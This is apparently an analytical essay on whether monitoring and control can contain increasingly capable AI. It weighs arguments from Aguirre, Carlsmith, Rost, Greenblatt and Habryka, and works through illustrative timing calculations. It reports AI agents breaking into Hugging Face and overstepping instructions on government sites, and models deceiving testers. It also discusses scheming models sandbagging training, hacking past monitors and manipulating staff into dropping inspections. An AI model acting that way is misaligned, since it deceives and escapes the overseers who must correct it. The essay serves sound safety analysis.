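Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. A novice cannot foresee which moves a strong chess program will make, but knows that it won't knock the board over. At noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies.

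In the strong form, the agent knows facts that people don't, so they wouldn't recognise that its strategy would work even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky imagines people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They could understand running cold river water over its surfaces, but if they saw a sketch of an air conditioner, they would have no idea that it would work.

The argument that monitoring must fail also assumes that overseers can block only the strategies they foresee or recognise. This is sometimes false. A proof checker rejects every invalid proof, including those that use tricks nobody has imagined, and the battery laboratory is protected from any strategy that works through its ten answers. Protecting against an AI with wider powers in the same way would require a limit that covers all its strategies at once, and the developers would have to be right about the facts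 on which that limit depends. Yudkowsky points out that every game and every computer is part of the physical world, which is far more complicated than any game. A limit that looks complete may therefore leave out something physical.

The people in the eleventh century could also refuse to build anything they didn't understand, but then they would have no air conditioning. They could build the air conditioner in a shed and discover that it cools the air, but a trial reveals only some of what a machine does. The chemists who introduced CFCs as refrigerants around 1930 showed that the compounds did not burn and were not very poisonous. Nobody realised until the 1970s that CFCs damage the ozone layer.

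### A chief executive at one-fiftieth speed

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, argues in *Control Inversion* that people could not meaningfully control even a superintelligence that meant well. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, retells the paper's main comparison, in which a human chief executive runs a human company but lives at one-fiftieth of its speed. An eight-hour night for the executive is 400 hours for the staff, or ten working weeks. The staff mean well, but they can't wait that long for every decision, so they work around the executive and gradually take over running the company.

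Aguirre has also compared the overseer to a potted fern that a loyal AI can question once a week. The AI has to decide everything else itself, so it is unclear in what sense the fern is in charge.

The comparison depends on the company continuing to work while its chief executive thinks. Human staff have customers and rivals who won't wait, but developers can pause an AI. If they pause it for every review, however, they lose much of its speed. Suppose the AI works 50 times as fast as people, and reviewing a piece of work takes a fraction *c* of the time that people would need to do it themselves. Work that would take people 50 hours then takes one hour to do and 50*c* hours to review, so the AI and its reviewers together are

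50 / (1 + 50*c*)

times as fast as people working alone. If review takes a tenth as long as doing the work, they are about eight times as fast. If it takes just as long, they are slightly slower than people who do the work themselves. Making the AI faster does not help much, because the combined speed can never exceed 1/*c*, which is ten in the first case. Denying Aguirre's premise therefore requires either work that is much easier to check than to do, or developers who are willing to give up most of the AI's speed.

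*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) treats such delays as a reason for optimism. In its simulations, compulsory approvals disproportionately reduced the advantage of the most intelligent agents, because those agents otherwise wasted little time on fruitless searching. Suppose one agent needs 100 days for a project and another needs one day. If approvals add ten days to each, the faster agent's advantage falls from a factor of 100 to ten. But the faster agent's owner also has far more to gain from skipping the approvals, because they make its project take eleven times as long and the slower agent's only a tenth longer.

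*Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power*, a summary of Aguirre's paper, sets a demanding standard for meaningful control. People must be able to understand the AI, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Monitoring could prevent a catastrophe without meeting all of these conditions. Aguirre also concedes that developers might be able to build controlled superintelligence if they used formally verified systems, took extreme care and expanded the systems' abilities gradually. He thinks they would have to reverse nearly all their current priorities to do this, so his argument is mainly about what developers are likely to do and does not show that control is impossible in principle.

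### Authority without understanding

Political institutions also have to oversee people who know more than their overseers. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar understanding. Rost asks what would happen if a superintelligence had a limited role in government and people could suspend or replace it. This differs from monitoring an AI that writes code, but the overseers would also have to judge decisions whose reasons they could not follow.

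Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. A US court allowed judges to consult a risk-scoring program called COMPAS in sentencing, although its maker kept the program's workings secret. People could have understood those workings if the company had disclosed them. Better tools might reveal a superintelligence's reasoning, but people still might not be able to follow it.

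Institutions usually have several checks, and one can be weak while the others still work. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can question its officials, compare inflation with the target, and replace the leadership. Rost argues that these checks would weaken together if the overseers could no longer judge the bank's performance for themselves. The AI company's layers of review can fail together for much the same reason.

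The argument assumes that overseers need to understand an agent to hold it to account. This assumption is more plausible for directing an agent than for stopping it. A guard who knows no physics can keep a physicist in a locked room, but may not know when it is safe to open the door and may have no way to check the physicist's account of what would happen if it stayed shut. To reject the assumption, a critic would have to show that people can judge the agent's results without following its reasons, or that they can stop the agent no matter how capable it is. Rost accepts that a more permissive theory would need roughly this kind of foundation and leaves open whether anyone can build such a theory.

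Rost also holds that some of the problems, those of accountability and of correcting or shutting down the AI, depend on present technical limits, though the paper adds that the tendency of the checks to fail together may be more fundamental. It identifies two problems that better institutional design could not solve, which concern legitimacy and domination. A company can monitor an AI without claiming that the AI has a right to govern anyone, so those two problems do not show that monitoring is impossible.

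### Using one superintelligence to stop another

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats monitoring as one way to limit an AI's options so that none gives it a real chance of taking over. Carlsmith considers the hypothesis that only one or more other superintelligent agents can stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. If so, these defenders may themselves be able to take over by cooperating with one another or with the AI they are supposed to stop.

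Carlsmith finds the hypothesis worryingly plausible but not obviously true. An AI might make plans that people can neither devise nor detect, and it might also act too fast for people to stop it. If a plan needs 1,000 harmful actions and overseers check one action in 1,000 at random, they have a 63% chance of checking at least one harmful action, but that does little good if the AI completes all 1,000 before anyone can respond.

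Rejecting the hypothesis would require showing that people could get enough superhuman help from tools that are not agents with their own goals. Proof checkers are not agents, but they work only when people can state exactly what they want proved. Even if the hypothesis is true, people might remain safe if they could keep the defending agents from colluding, or make cooperating with people more attractive to those agents than a takeover. Carlsmith does not rule these possibilities out, but is quite pessimistic about people relying mainly on limits to a superintelligence's options if they have only fairly weak AIs to help them.

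The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that AI monitoring can keep people in control while aligned AIs stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to stop them from endangering the world. Zvi reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that Barak does not expect this to succeed on the current path. It would need a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce. The proposal also depends on alignment, since the defending AIs must be trustworthy before they can do the monitoring.

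### The defensible claim

The impossibility arguments support the claim that people probably cannot both get most of the benefit of an AI's abilities and be confident that it will not cause a catastrophe, if two conditions hold. The first is that the AI is far more capable than every overseer they have good reason to trust. The second is that its work is too open-ended for them to prepare for every output or specify exactly which outputs are harmful.

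The claim that monitoring breaks down for strongly superhuman models is a judgment about a trade-off, and no theorem establishes it. As the capability gap between the AI and its overseers widens, the overseers have to give up more of what the AI could do for them to keep the same confidence. Whether an AI they can still monitor is useful enough depends on what they need it to do.

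## The reply that control need only hold for early transformative AI

Leading proponents of control do not claim that it would work on a superintelligence. Phuong, Jenner and colleagues expect control to become infeasible in the limit of vastly superintelligent AI, as they write in Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (July 2026). Proponents rely on the more modest claim that AI companies will build transformatively useful models before uncontrollable ones. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris made this claim in Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (January 2024). The dispute is therefore about whether AI can help make its successors safe before monitoring fails.

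The reply has five premises:

1. AI that is useful enough to reduce later risks will arrive before AI that developers cannot control.
2. Such AI need not be strongly superhuman at hacking, persuasion or distorting research.
3. Developers can tell whether a particular model is still controllable.
4. The period in which AI is both useful and controllable lasts long enough.
5. People can trust the work that AI does in that period.

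The premise about hacking, persuasion and research is the main reason to believe that useful AI will come before AI that can defeat its monitors, since these abilities are the most likely to let a model do so. Developers must also be able to tell when a model stops being controllable, or they will go on relying on monitors that no longer work. It is unclear how long the period will last and whether the research can be trusted.

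Greenblatt and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, discussed the reply in early 2024 in *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?*. Habryka had doubts about nearly every step of the reply, and Greenblatt defended it but conceded a good deal.

### Useful before uncontrollable

If AI improves gradually, the first model that can substantially reduce later risks will be only slightly more capable than that job requires. The reply therefore depends on whether a model capable enough for the job is already too capable to control.

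The possible jobs differ widely. Greenblatt suggests that AI companies and governments could use the wealth and power from roughly human-level AI to keep anyone from building stronger AI for a long time. At the other extreme, he considers using AI to build an AI so well aligned that people could safely give it full power over the world. He also mentions emulating human brains on computers and raising human intelligence biologically, but thinks only extremely capable AI could speed these up much. The premise is much easier to believe for gathering evidence of AI's dangers than for the more ambitious jobs.

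Habryka objects that nobody has a concrete plan for using mildly superhuman AI, and expects that using it to make real progress on alignment will be hard. Greenblatt answers that if people can already do something to prepare for uncontrollable AI, and future AI can do more work than today's researchers, then people can do the same things later with more help. Habryka replies that this way of thinking is perhaps what frightens him most about control, because it encourages companies to build powerful AI first and decide what to do with it afterwards. Greenblatt agrees that companies should have a plan in advance, and thinks it would probably be better to restrict AI scaling immediately, if that were feasible.

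Greenblatt's comparison supports the claim that AI will help with alignment, but not that it will help enough. If alignment mainly needs many experiments, cheap and competent AI labour could make a large difference. But if it needs an idea that no human researcher has come close to, people may be unable to control the AI that finds it.

AI companies already get a lot of useful work from models they don't release. In August 2026 Anthropic was using Claude Mythos 5 and a model it called Model 2 heavily for coding, data generation and work by AI agents, and had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This supports the expectation that useful AI will come early, but coding and data generation can speed up the development of dangerous models as easily as they can speed up safety research.

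A scheming model might also do less useful work than it could. If developers can get only a small part of the ability it can use for its own purposes, it could become uncontrollable before it becomes useful to them. Habryka's best guess was that developers could not train such a model to do long tasks well, because the model would not want this training to succeed and would be at least as good as people at preventing it.

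Greenblatt was more hopeful, because if the model already understands the task, training only has to redirect its goals. He guessed that this might take around 32 bits of information rather than 1,000. As a rough illustration, a random change to the model would work about once in 2^32 attempts, or four billion. That is a lot for random search but not for training, which makes many small improvements in a promising direction. He gave a 70% chance that training on about 10,000 examples would work for long tasks, even if the model did much of its reasoning in a form people could not read. Both were guessing about systems that did not exist, and Greenblatt said he was unsure how training would go in such a case.

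Even if usefulness comes first, developers could skip the controllable period, because models improve in jumps. Imagine a single scale of ability on which AI becomes transformative at 100 points and uncontrollable at 110. If each new model gains 20 points, the first to pass 100 could land anywhere between 100 and 120, so it has about an even chance of still being controllable. In general, if the controllable range is *w* points wide and each jump is *s* points, the chance is

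*w* / *s*

as long as *s* is larger than *w*. With jumps of ten points or less, at least one model would always land in the range. Developers can make the jumps smaller by testing a model partway through its training and stopping if necessary. But they may not know beforehand how large a jump will be. Model 2 was a noticeable improvement for many of Anthropic's internal tasks, for example, but it did not match the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

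### Hacking, persuasion and distorted research

A single scale of capability doesn't show whether a model's most dangerous abilities are more advanced than its useful ones. The dangerous abilities include hacking, persuasion, and distorting research. A model that can distort research is dangerous because it might convince the company that a bad safeguard works.

Most safety research does not seem to require any of these abilities at a strongly superhuman level. Researchers can write programs, run experiments and interpret the results well without being able to break into any computer or win over any colleague. Greenblatt therefore thinks control should be roughly possible for early systems "unless we get unlucky with the capability profile", meaning the mix of things a model is good and bad at.

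Bad luck of this kind is fairly likely with hacking. Finding flaws in programs takes much the same knowledge as writing good programs, so training a model to program will probably make it better at both. A developer could therefore end up with a model that hacks extremely well without having trained it to hack. People also want early AI to improve computer security, which means finding flaws before attackers do.

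Research ability and the ability to distort research are also closely related. A scientist who knows which experiment would settle a question also has a good idea of which one would only appear to settle it. Not every competent researcher can use this knowledge to fool colleagues, since they know the field too. But it would be odd for a model to be much better than people at safety research and no better at misleading them about it.

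Persuasion has less to do with programming, but Habryka doubts that a model would have to be especially clever to do damage with it. In Habryka's example, an AI tells its testers that their inspections violate its privacy or dignity. Some of the staff and some of the public would probably sympathize, and the resulting conflict could seriously hamper safety work.

Greenblatt proposes that a company handle AI welfare through a separate department and train its models not to argue against safety measures anywhere else. The company could also insert its own manipulative messages into about 1% of employees' conversations with AI and check whether the employees report them. Greenblatt thinks it would then be very hard for a model about as persuasive as a human to manipulate people unnoticed, and that catching it would provide valuable evidence. He admits that companies might find this hard to implement.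 If Habryka is right, the premise that the model falls short of strongly superhuman persuasion is too weak, because the staff must also be able to resist the persuasion it is capable of.

According to the news site Semafor, the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to deceive real people during safety tests. People of ordinary ability also try to deceive others, so the finding is better evidence that models will attempt deception than that they are unusually good at it.

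Habryka also worries that control could produce the abilities it is meant to guard against. When a company catches a model misbehaving and trains it not to, the model may learn mainly how to avoid being caught. Greenblatt expects such training to have this effect to some extent, but also to improve the model's goals and make it more cautious, and nobody knows how large each effect would be. The company could instead use the caught attempts to train only its monitors. It could also test its safeguards on the assumption that the model has had plenty of practice at avoiding detection, though fewer safeguards would pass.

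### What OpenAI's models could do in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had "critical" cyber capability. OpenAI says a model reaches this level if it can do either of two things without a person guiding each step. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them. The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, one level lower, at "high".

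OpenAI's doubts lasted less than a month. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the critical threshold. In expert-led assessments, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with restrictions on its most advanced hacking abilities.

Earlier that summer, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with their usual refusals reduced. None of the agents ran on Astra.

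None of this clearly counts as strongly superhuman. Teams of human specialists also find flaws in browsers and operating systems and work out how to exploit them, though they may need months. As far as OpenAI's account shows, Astra's advantage is that it can do this work quickly, on many systems, with little help. OpenAI was also reporting two of the newly found flaws to the affected software's maintainers, who could presumably understand and fix them.

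Experts could also study the intrusion afterwards. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining how the agents had behaved. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

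But experts may be able to explain an attack afterwards without having been able to stop it. If a model did irreversible harm in an afternoon, a clear explanation a month later would not help the people it harmed. This is a weakness in the premise, which rules out only attacks that experts could never understand. A model that was merely a very fast and skilful hacker might defeat its monitors with an attack that experts understood too late.

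However, the intrusion was not a fair test of control. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards it was using for its released products at the time of the intrusion would have prevented it. The incident therefore shows what the agents could do to another company without those safeguards, but it is weaker evidence of whether they could have overcome a determined effort to contain them.

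These facts weaken the premise about hacking but do not refute it. Models reached OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability when, by METR's assessment, AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This looks like the unlucky mix of abilities that Greenblatt had in mind. The undisclosed cryptographic flaws that unreleased models found later in the year are more worrying than Astra's results, because they had apparently escaped years of expert study. But experts could confirm at least one of them once they knew about it, and it is unclear whether a large human team with good tools could have found it.

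There is less evidence about persuasion and distorted research. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that models were becoming "superhuman" in some capabilities. That could be true of models that are extraordinary at mathematics and hacking but fairly ordinary at changing people's minds.

Proponents could also give up the part of the premise about hacking and still defend the reply. A company could assume that its model can break into any computer it can reach, and then let it reach very few. This would work for a model that reads papers and suggests experiments, but much less well for the imagined company's model, which has to work on the code that trains its successor, one of the most sensitive things the company has.

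### Doubts among the companies' own staff

In November 2026, many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills (2026) reported this for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources. The sources described the models as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

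OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility begins during training, and that it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. It also said it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

A model that is unsafe to release may still be safe enough to use under close supervision. Once a company releases a model, millions of people can try to misuse it, often where the company cannot see. The reply requires only that developers can safely use the model themselves, perhaps in a few closely watched projects. Doubts about whether a model is safe to release are therefore not direct evidence against the reply.

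The reported trouble in internal tests is more direct evidence, but its weight is hard to judge. The sources are anonymous, and "difficult to control" can describe anything from a model that oversteps its instructions to one that gets past every safeguard. Still, more than two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and in the responses Mills reports, neither company denied the difficulty.

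Mills also reports that the internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. One researcher warned that if companies keep going, models that really are smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safeguards will then stop working. Proponents of control have always accepted this, but the timing should trouble them, because some of the people who know the models best think control is already in difficulty, and AI has not yet found a way to make its successors safe.

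### Telling whether a model is still controllable

A company whose monitors find nothing may have a well-behaved model or one that can evade them, so the company has to measure the model's abilities directly to know when to stop relying on monitoring.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is partly encouraging. The company first published its framework for judging dangerous abilities in December 2023, well before any of its models came close to the critical level. When Astra did, OpenAI paused internal activities involving the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It did this within days of the relevant tests, before it was certain. Becoming certain took another three and a half weeks, which might have been too long to wait if Astra had been scheming.

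However, OpenAI was already working with Astra internally when the tests took place. Checking a model just before release may protect the public, but it is too late to protect the company from a model it has been using for months. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the intrusion and the early findings about Astra as reasons for strengthening safeguards at every stage of training.

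The critical threshold also measures how well a model can attack computer systems in general, not whether its developer can control it. OpenAI concluded that Astra met this threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Both conclusions could be true, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned, but this finding cannot help show that control would hold if Astra were scheming.

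Companies also judge their own models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, while OpenAI was slowing Astra's release, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. The companies were assessing different models, so both may have been right. But each had a commercial reason to prefer one answer, and outsiders have no agreed test for checking either judgment.

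Outside experts disagree even on roughly how capable AI is. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, MIT professor Max Tegmark warns that people are close to being outsmarted, while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that current systems are nowhere near matching people's general abilities. Resolving that dispute would not settle whether a model can be controlled, because a model could be worse than people at many things and still hack well enough to escape its monitors.

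Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. Habryka points out that people keep finding new ways to prompt models that substantially improve their performance, even on tasks that are easy to test. Greenblatt agrees that this is a serious problem for testers. If such methods improve greatly within a few years, testers have to estimate how well a model will perform with techniques nobody has invented yet. Greenblatt is somewhat reassured that models in 2024 could not draw out their own hidden abilities either, but later models may not share this limitation.

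Changes in how AI works could make old tests useless. Habryka's examples are models that keep learning while they work, and developers finding a way to use a billion times more computing on a single attempt at a task. Greenblatt concedes that such changes make it hard to be confident about control in advance. He says an especially bad case would be if the best controllable AI became uncontrollable simply because someone let it search for longer. Testing that model with a small amount of computing would not show much about what it could do with more.

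Errors in testing use up part of the range in which AI is both useful and controllable. In the earlier example, this range ran from 100 to 110 points. If a test can understate a model's ability by up to 8 points, a careful company has to stop when a model scores 102, because its true ability could be 110. If the test is in fact accurate, the company can use only two of the ten points. With jumps of 20 points between models, the chance that the first transformative model lands in the usable range falls from one in two to one in ten. If the test can understate ability by more than ten points, the company has to stop before any model scores 100.

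Better tests would let the company use more of the range. The company could also widen the range by improving its safeguards, so that more capable models stay controllable, or by choosing a job that a less capable model can do.

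## Whether there is enough time before much stronger models arrive

Suppose a company has a model that it can still control and that does useful safety research. The company then has to finish enough of that research before anyone builds a model that defeats its monitors. AI can speed up both the research and the development of the more dangerous model.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Let *R* be the number of years the safety research would take people working without AI, and *k* the factor by which AI speeds it up. The company also needs some set-up time, *s*, to put safeguards in place and learn to use the model well, and AI does not shorten this. The work then takes

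*s* + *R*/*k*

years. Nobody knows the true values, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If *s* is half a year and *R* is 20 years, the work takes 2.5 years at *k* = 10 and one year at *k* = 40.

That may sound manageable, but people trying to make AI more capable can use the same AI. Let *C* be the number of years people would need, without AI, to build the next dangerous model, meaning one that the company's monitors cannot handle. If *C* is five years and AI speeds up this work just as much, the dangerous model could arrive in *C*/*k* years, which is half a year at *k* = 10. The safety research would need another two years. The company would have to hold the dangerous model back for that long while its existing model carried on with the research. In general, the delay it needs is

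*D* = *s* + (*R* − *C*)/*k*.

If *R* is larger than *C*, a greater speed-up shortens this delay but never brings it below the set-up time. At *k* = 40, the dangerous model could arrive in under seven weeks, and the company would need to hold it back for ten and a half months. At *k* = 2, the model is two and a half years away, but the company would need to hold it back for eight years because the safety research takes more than ten years.

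The answer depends heavily on *R*. If the safety research would take people only five years, the same as the dangerous model, a delay equal to the set-up time would be enough. If it would take them 50 years, the delay needed at *k* = 10 would be five years. People who agree about how fast AI is improving can therefore disagree about whether there is enough time.

### Speeding up safety work more, or less

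AI may not speed up both kinds of work equally. If *k* now stands for the speed-up in safety work and *m* for the speed-up in capability work, the delay becomes

*D* = *s* + *R*/*k* − *C*/*m*.

The table keeps the earlier values of *s*, *R* and *C*.

| Safety speed-up (*k*) | Capability speed-up (*m*) | Safety research takes | Dangerous model could arrive in | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
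| 10 | 10 | 2.5 years | 0.5 years | 2 years |
| 40 | 10 | 1 year | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| 5 | 10 | 4.5 years | 0.5 years | 4 years |
| 10 | 40 | 2.5 years | 0.1 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 2 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | None |

In this example, the company needs a delay unless AI speeds up safety work at least five times as much as capability work, and even that is enough only because capability work is slow. If AI speeds up capability work tenfold, no speed-up in safety work is enough, because the dangerous model could arrive as soon as the company finishes setting up.

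Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks research on pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, could advance as suddenly as mathematics has. Pretraining research relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but its researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. He can conceive of a rapid series of fundamental advances "as soon as 2027". He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough for developers to safely use the full acceleration in pretraining.

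One reason to agree with him is that people have to do part of the work themselves, which limits the total speed-up however fast the AI is. A fortyfold speed-up, for example, is possible only if people do at most one fortieth of the original work. Capability researchers can often use a benchmark score to judge whether an idea worked, but safety researchers who suspect that the AI is scheming have to examine its results themselves, so more of their work stays at human speed.

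Developers can counter this by giving safety researchers more colleagues, more computing power and earlier access to new models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's documented working weeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and researchers moving from other areas. Extra staff shorten the work much as a higher *k* would, as long as there are enough separate problems to divide among them. AI seems to help most with safety problems that have a clear score, such as the one on which Anthropic's Claude agents far outperformed two researchers.

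### How fast AI is speeding things up now

The best outside measurement is METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, mostly because of AI. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3, according to conclusions quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The finding is also hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

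Doubling is much less than the tenfold speed-up in the example. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. Such self-reports are unreliable, but both figures could be roughly right if work that AI hasn't sped up took about 45% of the original time. In that case, even infinitely fast AI could only speed up the whole process by a factor of about 2.2 until it took over some of that work too. METR looked for bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months and found no significant ones, though its view changed several times as it learned more.

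The doubling may not be due to AI at all. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments that continued into 2026, notes that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in reasoning. Nobody credited coding agents with that jump, since they were not yet good enough. Anthropic may have had the same one-off jump a year later. If so, its current pace is weak evidence about *k*, and there is less reason to expect the pace to double again. METR had internal surveys, interviews and research data that nostalgebraist lacked, but readers cannot see most of what METR based its judgment on.

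Measured progress on everyday work also looks slower than the forecasts. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and 46% of those that would take two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that AI does far worse on messy real work than on benchmarks, and that forecasters who extrapolate from benchmarks expect superintelligence much too soon. The criticism is fair, although the success rate on the shorter tasks still doubled in seven months.

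Forecasters have mostly shifted to earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, a research group, now expects that in 2027 an AI will be able to do all of AI research as well as the best people, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Eli Lifland, one of its members, had expected this around 2030 before METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of it happening in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

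Even if such an AI arrived on schedule, it might not produce much stronger models quickly. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, describes disagreement over this speed as the main one behind most disputes about AI risk. Some people expect automated AI research to produce vastly superhuman AI within months. Others expect it to take years, because AI must also automate the factories that make its chips. Many sceptics think automated research would speed up progress modestly or just keep it from slowing. If the sceptics are right, *m* stays low, and the company has years to work before it needs to delay stronger models deliberately.

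### A rival two months behind

Suppose now that the company has a rival that is two months behind and does not intend to wait. The company can hold back its dangerous model for two months, but by then the rival will have built one anyway. At *k* = 10, the company's own dangerous model could be ready in six months and the rival's two months later, so the company has eight months in total. Setting up takes six of them. In the other two, the company does the equivalent of 20 months of human research, out of the 20 years it needs.

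Even if control worked perfectly throughout those eight months and the company's model never did any harm, the company would still not know afterward how to make the next model safe. It would then have to build that model unsafely or let the rival do so. The race objection therefore shows that successful monitoring can be of little use, not that monitoring fails.

The gaps in the example are close to the real ones. Leading US companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Under the example's assumptions, US companies could do the equivalent of five to ten years of safety research if they all agreed to wait until Chinese companies caught up. That is much better than 20 months but still well short of 20 years.

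A company's lead may last longer than it appears to, because catching up is easier than going first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that Chinese companies would push the frontier much further if American ones stopped. A careful company in the lead could also share its safety research with its rivals, who might use it if doing so took little money or effort. But the company cannot safely count on its lead lasting longer or on its rivals using the research, and it may not even know what they are doing. OpenAI says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

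### Pauses and waiting periods

Companies have nevertheless begun to slow down. OpenAI halted development in July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. That month, OpenAI listed its priorities as securing its research environments, expanding the monitoring of written reasoning, and doing alignment research. Better security and monitoring may postpone the danger by keeping a somewhat stronger model controllable, while alignment research reduces the work still to do.

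OpenAI paused training again in September, hours after disclosing that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, agents had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI wrote that the pause, which also covered evaluation of its most capable models, had come "at a real competitive cost".

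Anthropic has announced that it moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Mathur reports that no incident prompted the decision and that more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety and security projects. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that it was time to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that an "extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

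*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed legislation with a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. As worded, the rule would let the company use the new model for safety research during the wait, so it would speed up safety work relative to capability work as well as allow more time before stronger models arrive.

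Two analyses estimate how long these measures would delay stronger models, both using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

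Lifland also estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The table compares these estimates with the illustrative two years.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Share of two years |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | Under 1% |
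| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | 5% |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | 17% |
| US companies wait until China catches up | 6 to 12 months | 25% to 50% |

The two analyses share a model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right, and Lifland stresses that the estimates are highly uncertain. If AI speeds up research less than the model assumes, the waits would matter even less, but there would also be more time without them. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the year or two he wants. That seems correct unless the agency used its power to extend the wait.

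The delays amount to somewhat more when measured in research. At *k* = 10, 126 extra days allow about three and a half years' worth of human safety research. This could matter a great deal if the company were already close to a solution, but Lifland doubts that researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown.

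### Limits tied to monitoring

Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to train models beyond a certain level, set by log-perplexity and other measurements, until the developers' ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone might be a successor to monitors that read written reasoning. A fixed waiting period could end before the safety research succeeded, but this limit would last as long as the research took, so nobody would have to estimate *R* in advance.

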